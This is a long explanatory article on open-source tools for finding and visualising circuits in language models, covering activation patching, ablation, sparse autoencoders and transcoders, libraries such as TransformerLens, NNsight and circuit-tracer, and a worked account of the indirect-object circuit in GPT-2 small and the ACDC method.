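# Open-source tools for visualising circuits in language models and testing hypotheses about them

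## What a circuit is and how researchers intervene on a model

A circuit is the part of a language model's internal computation that produces a particular behaviour, such as completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by the calculations inside it. Researchers have released many free tools for this work, including programming libraries that record and overwrite a model's internal values and web pages that draw circuits as graphs. Using these tools requires a rough understanding of how a language model is built and what counts as a test of a claim about its internal computation.

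### From text to the next token

A language model takes a piece of text and scores every possible next token. Tokens are words or fragments of words, and each model splits text in its own way. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about an interpretability tool for newcomers, gives the example of "Colosseum", which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits into four tokens. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises step by step. A final "unembedding" step converts the finished vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, the software picks a token, and the model runs again on the lengthened text. A long reply therefore takes many runs, and most circuit research looks only at the run that predicts one chosen token.

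The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer contains two kinds of component, attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), and both read from the stream and add their output back into it:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

By this rule, the vector at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier components have added. Researchers rely heavily on this because they can split the sum into its terms and credit each term to the component that added it. Models also rescale the vector before passing it to each component, which complicates the split, so analysts usually treat the rescaling as fixed for a given input.

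An attention head moves information between positions. It can read from the current position and earlier ones, but not later ones. To determine how much to read from each position, the head computes a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at every position it can read. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and passes the results through a softmax, which gives a set of weights that sum to 1, called the attention pattern. The head also computes a "value" vector at each of these positions, which determines what it copies. It averages the value vectors using the weights, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at the current position.

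An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the layer's neurons. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while MLP layers often transform it or retrieve stored facts.

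### A circuit is a claim about causes

We can draw all of this as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph, a collection of nodes and edges that jointly contribute to some behaviour.

The standard small example is the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence. Given A B C A B, the model should predict C. In a two-layer model without MLPs, two attention heads are enough. A "previous-token head" in the first layer copies information about each token into the next position, so the position holding C also contains information about B. An "induction head" in the second layer, operating at the final B, attends to the position holding C because it contains information about B, and raises the logit for C. The nodes of this circuit are the two heads, and the edge between them is the information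 that the first writes and the second reads. The much-studied indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small has the same kind of structure but more heads.

If such a subgraph is a circuit, the model should stop continuing repeated sequences when a researcher disturbs the two heads, but not when they disturb something unrelated. Because the model's text alone can't confirm this, the researcher has to stop the calculation partway, read the activations (the internal values at a given layer and position), replace them with different ones and let the model finish. This requires access to the parameters, so the work uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Companies that sell access to a model through a chat window normally don't allow this kind of intervention. Researchers don't need to keep the parameters on their own machines, though. PatchLens, for instance, sends its experiments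 to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared service that hosts large open-weight models and carries out interventions on request.

### Patching: one pair of prompts, worked through

The basic intervention is activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another prompt. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes it as three runs. The clean run uses a prompt that shows the behaviour. The corrupt run uses a similar prompt with a different correct answer. The patch run repeats one of these but overwrites a chosen activation with the value saved from the other, and the model recalculates everything downstream.

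*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" as its pair of prompts. Researchers usually measure the effect with the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct token (here Rome) minus the logit of a chosen wrong one (here Paris). The figures below and the three MLP layers A, B and C are invented.

| Run (all numbers invented) | Rome | Paris | Logit difference |
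|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt (Colosseum) | 15.0 | 11.0 | +4.0 |
| Corrupt prompt (Louvre) | 10.0 | 13.0 | −3.0 |
| Corrupt prompt, layer A from the clean run | 13.0 | 12.5 | +0.5 |
| Corrupt prompt, layer B from the clean run | 10.1 | 13.0 | −2.9 |
| Corrupt prompt, layer C from the clean run | 10.0 | 10.5 | −0.5 |
| Clean prompt, layer A from the corrupt run | 12.5 | 11.5 | +1.0 |

The logit differences of the two unpatched runs are 7 apart. Patching layer A into the corrupt run moves the difference by 3.5, half of the gap, so layer A's output carries much of what distinguishes the Colosseum from the Louvre. Patching layer B moves it by only 0.1, or about 1%, so we can set that layer aside for now. Layer C appears to recover 2.5, or 36%, but the patch only lowers the logit for Paris and leaves the logit for Rome unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch can improve the logit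 difference just by damaging the model, because the corrupt run starts out favouring the wrong answer and damage tends to lower that answer's logit. Printing both logits every time helps to catch this.

They still trust the logit difference more than other metrics. A component that favours city names in general raises the logits for Rome and Paris by about the same amount, so its effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Logits also suit a model whose components add their outputs together, because a component that adds 2 to a logit does so more or less regardless of what the other components have done. The same addition can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

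The direction of the patch also matters. Denoising copies clean values into a corrupt run to test whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupt values into a clean run (the last row of the table) to test whether the component is necessary to keep it. The two can give different results. If a behaviour needs two components at once, noising either one breaks it, but denoising either one alone restores nothing because the other is still corrupt. If either component is enough on its own, denoising finds both, but noising finds neither because the undisturbed component maintains the behaviour. Real models do contain backup components of this sort. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which they compensated for about 0.7 of a lost contribution, so a head that contributes 10 logit units would appear to contribute 3.

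Patching can also only find components that respond to a difference between the two prompts. With "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", it finds components that depend on which leader is named. It misses the components that make the model answer with a country, because they do the same thing in both runs. Replacing the Louvre prompt with an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would make the same procedure trace the language of the text instead of the landmark.

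### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Patching has a blunter relative called ablation, which removes a component's contribution and records what breaks. Barez and colleagues write both as one formula:

effect of a component = score on the normal run − score with the component's activation replaced

The score is typically the logit difference. Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, mean ablation with its average over many prompts, and resample ablation with its value from one other prompt. Resample ablation is therefore the same operation as noising.

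The choice of ablation method can change the result. For example, a head could write the value 5 on every prompt. Its output carries no information about the Colosseum, but later layers have learned to rely on that 5. Zero ablation removes it and may ruin the prediction, which makes the head look important. Mean and resample ablation both put back a 5, so the prediction stays the same. Zero has no special meaning inside the model, and a value the model has never processed can cause damage that has little to do with the behaviour under study.

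Mean ablation is safer than zero ablation, but it can also set a component to a value it never produces. Rai and colleagues relay an example in which a component's activations lie on a circle. If it produces only (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), its mean is (0, 0), which is not one of those values. Resampling always uses a value that the component took on some prompt, but the result then depends on which prompt was used. Heimersheim and Nanda accept that dependence because it lets the researcher choose what to vary and what to hold constant. They generally recommend patching with well-chosen prompts over zero or mean ablation.

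### Why researchers looked beyond neurons

Heads and MLP layers make convenient nodes, but they are large. Researchers can know that layer A matters for landmarks and still know little about what it does. The neuron is the obvious smaller unit, and early researchers tried to explain networks one neuron at a time. But a single neuron often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated things, a problem called polysemanticity. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that attention heads have the same problem.

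The leading explanation for this is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A feature is something like "this text is in French" or "this token is part of a landmark's name". A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other. If a model represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and any one neuron then takes part in many of them.

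Most features are absent most of the time, so overlap does far less damage than it would if they were all active at once. In the extreme case, two features that are never negative share one number, and the model stores the first minus the second. When at most one is present, the model can read both values back, because a stored 3 means the first has strength 3 and the second is absent, while a stored −3 means the reverse. The scheme fails only when both are present. Strengths of 3 and 2, for example, are stored as 1, which reads as a weak version of the first feature and none of the second. If each feature appears independently on 1% of tokens, both appear together on about one token in 10,000. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the general result for two features in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a readout that can cut off negative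 values recovers nearly all of the variation in both, whereas a purely linear readout always misses at least half of the variation in each.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since they also appear when a network's feature directions are all at right angles but do not line up with its neurons. The case against interpreting individual neurons is also unsettled. Barez and colleagues mention recent findings that neurons inside MLP layers are more interpretable than researchers had assumed.

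### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If superposition is roughly right, the remedy is to stretch each activation out into a much longer list in which every feature has its own entry. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that researchers train for this purpose on activations from one place in the model. It has an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(E h + b)

ĥ = D z + c

Here h is the activation and z is the longer list, while ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. E and D are matrices, b and c are vectors, and training sets all four. The output ĥ should come out as close to h as possible. Each entry of z is one feature in the stricter sense that circuit tools use: a unit of a learned dictionary that should be active only when some recognisable concept or pattern is present. The matching column of D is the direction which that feature adds to the activation. Training minimises

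‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity, so the network learns to rebuild each activation from a few features. For an activation of width 1,000, one might train a dictionary of 8,000 features. Some designs drop the second term and keep only the k largest entries on each token, where k is often 32. Training doesn't label the features, so people or other language models read the passages on which a feature is most active and propose a label.

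An SAE describes what an activation contains at one point. It does not explain how an MLP layer turned its input into its output, and a circuit needs that step. A transcoder supplies it with the same two equations and a different target. It reads the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output:

z = ReLU(E h_in + b)

predicted MLP output = D z + c

Each feature now has a row of E that determines what activates it and a column of D that determines what it writes, so an analyst can trace an influence through the layer rather than only up to it. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) writes only to the output of its own layer, while a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has additional decoders and also writes to all later layers. Circuits whose nodes are such features are called feature circuits, to distinguish them from component circuits, which are made of heads and MLP layers. Several current tools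 build their attribution graphs from transcoder features.

Neither kind of dictionary reproduces the original activations exactly. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers put an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. Much of what the dictionary misses can be predicted from the original activation, so it is not pure noise. Feature circuits therefore often include error nodes, which hold whatever the dictionary failed to capture and which nobody can label.

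### Correlation, cause and complete explanation

When someone announces that a component "does" landmark locations, the evidence may support any of three claims, and it helps to keep them apart.

The weakest claim is that the component is correlated with the behaviour. Researchers often establish this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final unembedding step to an intermediate layer and lists the highest-ranked tokens. When Lincroft and colleagues apply it to an Eiffel Tower prompt, "France" ranks first and "Paris" third at the token "Tower" in layer 20. This shows that information about the location is present at that point, but not whether any later layer uses it.

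The claim that the component causes the behaviour is stronger, and testing it requires an intervention. In the same example, copying that layer-20 state into layer 20 while the model processes "The Colosseum is in the city of" changes the prediction from "Rome" to "Paris". This is causal evidence for one activation and one pair of prompts.

Claiming that the circuit is the whole explanation is a much bigger step. A layer that supplies facts about Paris may be one of several routes to the same answer, and a successful patch on one route doesn't show how many others exist. The usual test is to keep the proposed circuit intact, ablate everything outside it, and measure how much of the behaviour survives. The degree to which it survives is called the circuit's faithfulness. Barez and colleagues say that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variance in behaviour, and that few are small, necessary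 and sufficient all at once. Even a high score holds only for the kinds of prompt used in the test.

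## Which tool does which part of the work

Circuit software covers five jobs: reading and changing a model's activations, finding circuits made of heads and MLP layers, finding circuits made of features, training the dictionaries that supply those features, and viewing the results. Few libraries do all five. For example, circuit-tracer, a widely used tool for feature circuits, relies on another library to run the model and on pretrained transcoders. Researchers therefore tend to install several libraries, and which ones work often depends on the model they want to study.

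### Reading and changing activations

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after he left Anthropic's interpretability team and found little open software for looking inside models. Given a model's name and a prompt, the library returns the logits and internal activations. The user can also attach hooks, which are small functions that run at a chosen point in the calculation and can overwrite the value there. Patching and ablation need little more than this. The quick-start example in the TransformerLens README runs GPT-2 small without a graphics card (GPU).

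In early versions of TransformerLens, the maintainers had to rewrite every model architecture in the library's own code, so support for new models lagged. On 17 April 2026, Larson (2026) announced a new class, TransformerBridge, in *TransformerLens 3.0*. It keeps the model's original code from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish open-weight models, and adds a uniform set of hooks around it. TransformerLens supported about two dozen model families at version 2.0 and now supports around 9,000 models from about 50 architecture families.

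Upgrading can change a researcher's numbers. The old loading class, HookedTransformer, adjusted a model's weights by default to make them easier to analyse, while the bridge leaves them unchanged. One adjustment in effect subtracts the average logit from every logit. If that average is 3, logits of 15 for Rome and 11 for Paris become 12 and 8. The logit difference is still 4, but single logits and intermediate activations won't match older results. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` restores the old adjustments. Larson intends to remove HookedTransformer in the next major version. The bridge also launched without the old option for spreading a model over several GPUs.

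NNsight does the same job, but it records the steps of an intervention before running them. The user writes the intervention in ordinary PyTorch, the standard library for building neural networks, and NNsight stores the steps as an "intervention graph". Recording the steps first lets the software send them to another computer to run (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024, *NNsight and NDIF*). The same experiment can run on the user's own machine or on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which is free for researchers. NDIF runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, and hosts models including Llama-3.1-405B. At two bytes per parameter, that model's weights alone need 810 GB, far more than any single GPU holds.

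pyvene, from Stanford's NLP group, is another library for reading and editing activations. Two newer options suit large jobs, and both build on vLLM, a program for running language models at high speed. Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, released the software that now runs all of the interpretability website Neuronpedia's production work. It offers 34 standard points for reading and writing activations, and Lin reports more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's own library on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The developers of *vLLM-Lens* measured theirs at about 20% slower than plain vLLM. Both figures come from the developers' own benchmarks.

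### Finding circuits of heads and MLP layers

TransformerLens and NNsight let a researcher patch any component they choose, while ACDC and EAP-IG automate the choice. ACDC tests the edges in the model's graph by removing them one at a time, and keeps those that matter. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate the importance of every edge at once. Both take pairs of clean and corrupt prompts plus a metric such as the logit difference, and both began as research code attached to a paper. Auto-Circuit packages EAP-IG and its simpler predecessor, EAP, with tests based on patching. It handles a fixed set of tasks on models about the size of GPT-2, according to *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026).

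Seth and colleagues argue for their own library, CircuitKIT, which offers 13 discovery algorithms through one interface. They tested six of these on GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. The other seven have passed only a check on GPT-2 with the indirect-object task, so for now they are better suited to comparing methods than to studying a new model. CircuitKIT outputs a file with a score for each component and the model, task and algorithm used. The library's evaluation and pruning tools read this file.

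CircuitKIT also helps prepare data. If a researcher has clean prompts but no corrupt ones, as with a spreadsheet of questions and answers, the library can build the corrupt prompts from a template or use one of two algorithms that need only clean prompts.

CircuitKIT builds on TransformerLens 2, and its developers list support for version 3 as planned, so it should have its own Python environment. It is also source-available rather than open source. Anyone can read the code, but the company behind it, Lexsi Labs, publishes it under its own licence (LSAL v1.1), and other companies should check the terms before building on it.

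### How circuit-tracer works

Anthropic released circuit-tracer on 29 May 2025 so that outsiders could apply its circuit-tracing method to open-weight models. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the tool in the Anthropic Fellows program, and Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia, the site Decode Research runs.

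An earlier library, feature-circuits, could find, draw and intervene on circuits made of SAE features, but users first had to build a dataset and a metric. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) report in *circuit-tracer* that the largest model in earlier open-source work had 2 billion parameters. Their library needs only one prompt, and they tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters. At about the same time, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released Attribute, another open implementation of Anthropic's algorithm.

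The central object in circuit-tracer, ReplacementModel, holds a language model and a transcoder for each of its MLP layers. The user loads it by naming the model and the set of transcoders. The user then passes this object and a prompt to a function that returns an attribution graph, which records the direct effects among tokens, features, errors and output logits. The same object can then run the model with chosen features turned up or down. A local web page displays the graph and lets the user label and group its nodes.

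Memory is the main difficulty, because transcoders can be much larger than the model they explain. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers. Every feature needs a decoder vector of 2,048 numbers for its own layer and another for each later layer:

16 + 15 + … + 1 = 136 decoder matrices

136 × 65,536 × 2,048 ≈ 18 billion numbers

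The model itself has only about 1 billion parameters. At two bytes per number, the decoders alone take up roughly 37 GB.

By default, circuit-tracer keeps the decoders on disk and loads them onto the GPU only as needed. This works well because most features are inactive on any one prompt, and inactive features contribute nothing. Hanna and colleagues say that a ReplacementModel therefore uses about as much memory as the original model.

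circuit-tracer can run the model with either of two libraries, which it calls backends. The default, TransformerLens, is faster and uses less memory. The NNsight backend is still experimental, but it works with most language models on Hugging Face. With the default backend, ReplacementModel is a subclass of HookedTransformer, which Larson plans to remove. circuit-tracer's maintainers will then have to adapt that backend or keep it on an older version of TransformerLens.

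Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma-2-2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. The free GPUs on Google Colab, a service that runs Python notebooks in the browser, just meet the lower figure. Model size is not a perfect guide, since the demonstration notebook for Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model, requires a local GPU. Long prompts also need more memory, because the number of active features grows with the length of the prompt and the table of effects among them grows with the square of that number. To limit memory use, the command-line version keeps at most 7,500 feature nodes by default.

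According to its page on the package index PyPI, version 0.5.0 of *circuit-tracer* was built from a personal fork of the code, but the citation on that page points to Decode Research's repository. Researchers who want others to reproduce a result should record which of the two they used.

### Models with published transcoders

A backend that can load a model isn't enough, because circuit-tracer also needs transcoders for that model. In May 2026, PyPI listed these sets:

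- Gemma-2 (2B): per-layer transcoders from Google DeepMind's original Gemma Scope, and two cross-layer sets with 426,000 and 2.5 million features.
- Llama-3.2 (1B): one per-layer set and one cross-layer set.
- Qwen-3 (0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B): per-layer transcoders.
- GPT-OSS (20B): a cross-layer transcoder.
- Gemma-3 (270M to 27B): per-layer transcoders for both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned models, which require the NNsight backend.

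The last two entries go beyond the 14 billion parameters that Hanna and colleagues tested. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*) added support for another family of per-layer transcoders, which researchers at Meta had trained to keep only the k largest features.

For Gemma 3, the main collection is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind announced in December 2025. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs and "skip-transcoders" for every layer of the 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B models, as well as dictionaries that span several layers. A skip-transcoder adds a direct linear path from the MLP's input to its output, so its features only have to account for what that path misses. The release post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, recommends skip-transcoders for attribution graphs. It also suggests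 using dictionaries with about 16,000 features per layer rather than 262,000 when compute is limited, although the wider ones allow a richer analysis.

### Training new dictionaries

A researcher whose model isn't on the list has to train transcoders or study a different model. SAELens, which David Chanin develops at Decode Research, trains SAEs of several designs and loads published ones, including those in Gemma Scope 2. It reached version 6 in July 2025, and in April 2026 Chanin added a benchmark of 16,000 artificial features whose true values are known. EleutherAI's sparsify is another library for training sparse dictionaries.

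Cross-layer transcoders need more specialised software. EleutherAI adapted sparsify into clt-training, which saves disk space by computing the model's activations as training proceeds. Lin (2025) recommends it to people with few GPUs in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. CLT-Forge can also compute activations during training, or it can compute them once and store them, which is faster if training uses each one several times.

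The Llama-3.2-1B transcoder described above took Draye and colleagues 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 136 GPU-hours, with 300 million tokens of text. Its stored activations would have filled about 20 TB uncompressed. Compression reduced this to around 4 TB by the paper's estimate, though the maximum compression ratio it reports would give closer to 6 TB. This is a lot of computing and storage for a model with 1 billion parameters, which helps explain why so many circuit studies use the same few models. CLT-Forge passes its finished transcoders to circuit-tracer, which computes the graphs.

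### Viewing results in Neuronpedia and CircuitsVis

Neuronpedia is a website where people can explore features and draw circuits without writing code. Johnny Lin created it and made its code public in March 2025. Decode says the code and data are under the MIT license, which permits almost any reuse. Each feature has a page showing the passages that activate it most, the tokens it makes more likely, and a label, usually written by a language model. Users can search more than 50 million features and other directions by label text, and other programs can search them through the site's API.

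The site also runs circuit-tracer on its own hardware. Visitors can enter a prompt to get an attribution graph, group its nodes and share the result as a link. The service began with Gemma-2-2B and added Qwen3-4B in August 2025, at first with a limit of 64 tokens per prompt. Gemma 3 followed in January 2026, as Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*. Ordinary circuit-tracer graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, but since April 2026 Neuronpedia has also offered graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include attention features, using a method from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University.

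Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, lists five releases between May and October 2026. The most useful for component circuits is HeadVis, released in June, which lets users browse more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. Several of the others, such as tools that turn activations into text, help users interpret a model's internal state but don't draw circuits. In November, Neuronpedia added pages for 8.6 million neurons in nine models.

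CircuitsVis draws interactive displays, such as attention patterns, inside a Python notebook, and the TransformerLens demonstration notebook installs it for that purpose. It suits a researcher who has already found an interesting attention head and wants to check which tokens the head attends to.

### The main tools compared

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Models | Hardware | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
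| TransformerLens 3 | Model name, prompt, optional hooks | Logits and activations | About 9,000 | A CPU for GPT-2 small, a GPU for large models | Open source |
| NNsight with NDIF | PyTorch code that reads or edits activations | The values the code saves | PyTorch models locally; hosted models include Llama-3.1-405B | The user's own machine, or NDIF's | Open source; NDIF is free for researchers |
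| CircuitKIT | Model and task data, usually with prompt pairs | Scores for heads, MLP layers or neurons | Those that TransformerLens 2 loads | Enough memory for the model and, for most methods, its gradients | Source-available (LSAL v1.1) |
| circuit-tracer | Prompt, model and transcoders | Attribution graph; new outputs after feature edits | Those with transcoders | One GPU: 15 GB for Gemma-2-2B, up to 40 GB for larger models | Open source |
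| SAELens | Model and training text, or the name of a published SAE | A sparse autoencoder | Many open-weight models | Depends on the model and dictionary size | Open source |
| CLT-Forge | Model and training text | Cross-layer transcoder, feature labels and graphs | Tested on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | Eight H100s for 17 hours at 1B, plus several TB of disk for stored activations | MIT |
| Neuronpedia | Prompt typed into a web page | Graphs, feature pages and steered text | Graphs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma 3, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B | A web browser | MIT |

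These licences cover only the software. Language models and transcoders have their own terms, and users must log in to Hugging Face before downloading some models, including Llama and Gemma.

### Where to start

Neuronpedia's graph page for Gemma-2-2B is the easiest way to start without writing code. It has a worked example, "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", that newcomers can examine before entering their own prompt. Gemma-2-2B is also a better first choice than the newer models because the site lets users change the model's features from within the graph.

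If you have one GPU, you can study feature circuits with circuit-tracer. Its tutorial notebook runs on a free Colab GPU, and the same code works on a local card with 15 GB or more. For circuits of heads and MLP layers, you can use GPT-2 small in TransformerLens. The model is small enough to patch thousands of times, and Auto-Circuit or CircuitKIT can automate the search. If a model is too large for your card, NNsight can send the experiment to NDIF.

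**A cluster** lets a team trace many prompts in parallel, or run interp-engine or vLLM-Lens on models that need several GPUs. It doesn't make a single circuit-tracer graph much easier to compute, because the library is designed to run with the whole model on one GPU. A cluster also makes it practical to train transcoders with CLT-Forge for a model that has none. A 1-billion-parameter model is a sensible first attempt because Draye and colleagues have published the resources needed.

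## Finding a circuit made of attention heads and MLP layers

To find a component circuit, a researcher picks a behaviour, writes prompts that produce it, and removes connections from the model until only those the behaviour needs are left. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) found that researchers had discovered several earlier circuits this way, and they automated the slowest step, removing connections. The most-studied example came before this automation. In 2022, a team at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, worked out by hand the circuit in GPT-2 small that identifies who receives an object in a sentence. This was a large job for its time because GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

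### Stating the behaviour as a choice between two tokens

The task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. A typical prompt is:

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. John is the subject and appears twice. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose the task partly because a short rule solves it: list the names, cross out any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains. The answer is also a single token, so one run of the model is enough to score it. They generated prompts from 15 templates, using only single-token names, places and objects. Prompts from the same template therefore line up position by position, so researchers can swap activations between them.

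The main metric was the logit difference between the two names, which averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. A difference of that size makes Mary about 35 times as likely as John.

Before looking for a circuit, it helps to check that the model can do the task. GPT-2 small ranked Mary above John on 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' prompts. The figure is lower when the right name has to outrank every token in the vocabulary. On that test, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) measured 92% on its own IOI prompts, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%. All three figures are high enough to make the task worth studying. But GPT-2 small correctly answered only 6% of *MIB*'s four-choice questions about the colours of objects, so there is no working mechanism for a circuit search to find.

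### Writing the corrupt prompts

Each clean prompt needs a corrupt version that changes only the information under study. Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name repeats and neither Alice nor Bob is the obvious answer. Patching therefore identifies heads that depend on the repeated name and excludes those that only track grammar.

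Wang and colleagues also computed the averages for mean ablation from these three-name prompts. Every ordinary IOI prompt repeats a name, so averages over those prompts would have preserved the signal that some name appears twice, which would have continued to help the model.

### Path patching and the indirect-object circuit

Ordinary activation patching shows that a head matters, but not how its influence reaches the output. When a researcher patches a head in layer 7, every later head can respond to the change. The measured effect mixes what the head writes directly to the logits with what it does through other heads. Path patching separates these routes by choosing a sender head and a receiver, and takes four runs of the model:

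1. Run the corrupt prompt and save all activations.
2. Run the clean prompt and save all activations.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's output taken from the corrupt run and every other head held at its clean value. The MLP layers recalculate as normal. Save the value that the receiver now gets.
4. Run the clean prompt a last time, overwrite only the receiver with the saved value, and let everything after it respond. Record the logit difference.

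The third run holds the other heads' outputs fixed, so the change in the sender's output reaches the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLP layers.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They patched the path from each head to the logits, and three heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) caused large drops in the logit difference. The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. These heads attend mainly to "Mary". To test whether they copy names in general, the researchers passed the vector for a name through each head's weights and then through the unembedding step. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers. Patching two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, raised the logit difference, so these heads normally reduce the model's preference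 for the right answer.

The researchers next investigated why the name movers attend to Mary rather than John. Path patching with the name movers' queries as the receiver identified four heads in layers 7 and 8. These heads read from the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from the first "John". The researchers named them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject. Two more rounds of path patching identified the heads that detect the repeated name. The finished circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads.

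| Head type | Number | What the heads do on the example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" into the next position |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the same repetition, using what the previous-token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry that signal to the last position and steer the name movers away from "John" |
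| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over when a researcher ablates the name movers |

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the attention heads outside the circuit, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. They left the MLP layers in place, and the model can't do the task without those after the first. The circuit therefore describes the attention heads' role but leaves the MLP layers' role unexplained.

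### How the choice of corrupt prompt changes the result

The results of patching the S-inhibition heads depend heavily on the corrupt prompt. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads pass on both which name is repeated and where it first appeared. They tested this by patching the four heads' outputs from different corrupt prompts into the original prompt. The table gives example prompts of each type, with logit differences averaged over many prompts.

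| Prompt that supplied the S-inhibition outputs | What differs from the original | Logit difference after patching |
|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John …, John gave | Nothing | 3.55 |
| When Alice and Bob …, Bob gave | The repeated name | 2.45 |
| When John and Mary …, John gave | Where the repeated name first appears | −0.99 |
| When Mary and John …, Mary gave | Both | −3.16 |

For the same S-inhibition heads in the same model, the drop is 1.1 in the second row and about 4.5 in the third, where John becomes the more likely output. Someone who tried only the second row would conclude that these heads play a modest part. A search that keeps every component above a fixed cutoff could easily include them with one set of corrupt prompts and discard them with the other.

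Mueller and colleagues say that the corrupt prompt largely defines the task. If it replaces one name with a random name, for example, researchers find the circuit for preferring the right name to a random one, not the circuit for producing the right name at all. Their benchmark therefore fixes the corrupt partner of every prompt, so that two methods can't get different results just because their users wrote different pairs.

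A circuit search that compares two prompts can miss parts of a model that rely only on information the prompts share. Conmy and colleagues tested their method on tiny transformers that other researchers had built to carry out a known program, so they could compare the results with the correct circuit. The search left out the parts that used only each token's position, which is the same in both prompts. To find them, the researchers also had to scramble the position information in the corrupt runs.

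A researcher should keep the two prompts the same length, change one thing at a time, and run the search with more than one kind of corruption.

### ACDC: removing edges one at a time

Path patching by hand takes a lot of judgement about where to look next. It also doesn't scale well. Every head and MLP layer in GPT-2 small can feed every later one through the residual stream, and counting a head's queries, keys and values as separate inputs gives about 32,000 edges. ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit Discovery, tests them in turn:

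1. Start with the whole model, at the output.
2. Take one edge leading into the current node and replace what it carries with the value from the corrupt run.
3. Measure how far the predictions now are from the full model's. If the distance has grown by less than a threshold, τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.
4. When all the edges into that node are done, move to the next node back, and continue to the input.

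The distance is usually the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they diverge. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold τ is 0.05 and the divergence is currently 0.20. Removing one edge raises the divergence to 0.22, an increase of less than τ, so that edge stays out. Removing the next raises it to 0.31, an increase of more than τ, so that edge goes back in. Each comparison is with the current circuit, so many small increases can add up to a large one.

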